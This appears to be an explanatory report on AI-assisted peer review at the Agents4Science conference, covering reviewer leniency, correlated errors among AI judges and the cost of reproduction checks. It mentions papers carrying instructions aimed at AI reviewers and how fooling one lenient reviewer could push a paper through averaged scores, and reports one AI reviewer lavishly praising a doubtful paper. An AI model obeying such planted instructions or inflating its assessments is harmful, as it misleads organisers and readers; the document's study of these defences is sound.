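Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, used both AI and human reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it handled 253 complete submissions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every paper from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

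Two automatic checks ran alongside the reviews. One searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one reference in about 56% of the papers. Some of these flags may have been false alarms, since the organisers don't report confirming each one by hand, as GPTZero did. The other check looked for instructions aimed at the AI reviewers and caught two papers, neither of which was accepted. This shows the check can work, but not how many attempts it missed or whether the two papers would have been accepted if it hadn't caught them.

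The AI reviewers differed greatly in leniency. On a six-point scale, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.2. On the 79 papers that people also reviewed, Gemini's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 2.7 points. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking", while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only the favourable results.

Averaging the scores gave a lenient reviewer a lot of influence. A paper with scores of 3, 3 and 6 averages 4, so an author could get it to the human stage by fooling only one of the three reviewers. Requiring at least two scores of 4 or more would have prevented this, but might also have screened out some good papers.

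Hiding the AI reviews from the human experts was sensible because it stopped inflated praise from influencing them. But the experts saw only papers that the AI reviewers had scored highly, and, like the AI reviewers, they mostly had to judge what the authors had written. The organisers don't describe anyone rerunning the experiments.

### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

Adding another AI reviewer is easier than rerunning an experiment, but it helps less if it tends to miss the same flawed papers as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of flawed papers. If their errors are independent, the share missed by both is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the second misses 80% of the papers that the first missed, that share is 24% (0.3 × 0.8).

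In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of flawed papers and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means the reviewers always miss the same papers. In the 24% example, the correlation is about 0.71.

Measured correlations between AI judges' errors are high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. On a set of safety questions, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were wrong an average of 29% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.60. The formula implies that two such judges would both be wrong in about 21% of cases, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. A majority vote of all three was right 68% of the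 time, slightly less often than the average single judge.

The same three judges were correct about 92% of the time on a more general test, but they still made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Ten judges based on smaller models, with a correlation of about 0.21, provided as much information as about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models, with a correlation of 0.56 on the general test, provided as much as 1.4.

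Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In these tests, leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as three models from Google did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did accurate models generally. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate on the general test than that of the three leading models.

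These experiments didn't involve papers or attackers. A second reviewer probably helps more against an attack tuned to one model, since such attacks often work less well on other models. It probably helps least against a careful fabrication, because both reviewers lack the same information needed to detect it.

Adding reviewers can also cause more false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound papers, their errors are independent, and one flag is enough to reject a paper, 19% of sound papers will be rejected. An operator with a limited budget would often do better to spend it on a different kind of check, such as a citation look-up or a rerun. These can also fail, but for different reasons from a reviewer who believes a false table.

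### Cost, and claims that nobody can rerun

Citation look-ups are cheap enough to run on every paper, but reproduction costs more. In RECLAIM, an attempt cost an average of $12.21, or $66 for each confirmed reproduction. At the same cost per attempt, one attempt for each of the 22,977 papers at AAAI-26 would cost about $280,000, while the AI reviews there cost less than a dollar each. The true cost of reproduction would probably be higher, because RECLAIM excluded experiments that needed more than 96 hours on a high-end chip and used relatively cheap models.

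A conference could save money by checking only the papers it has chosen to accept. Checking each of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 once would cost about $65,000. The conference could also check a random sample, which would give every author a reason to keep complete records and code that runs. Because agents often fail on sound papers, the conference should respond to a failure by asking for the missing details before it considers rejection.

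Some claims can't practically be checked by repeating the study. A clinical trial may take years, a survey taken during an election can't be repeated afterwards, and patient records are confidential. The operator can still look for evidence outside the author's control. For the hospital paper, an editor could contact the second hospital, using contact details from the hospital's own website instead of the paper. The hospital might run the paper's code on its records and return only the accuracy, so patient data would stay at the hospital.

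An editor could also ask the ethics committee whether it approved the study. Approval would show that someone had planned the research, but not that the reported numbers are correct. Similarly, if someone claims that the security team approved a pull request, a maintainer can ask the team.

If no check is possible, the operator can mark the claim as unverified and ask whether the remaining evidence justifies acceptance. This disadvantages honest authors whose evidence is confidential, so a human editor should decide how much weight the claim deserves. Without the results from the second hospital, though, the reviewer's original objection still stands, because the authors have shown their method working at only one hospital.
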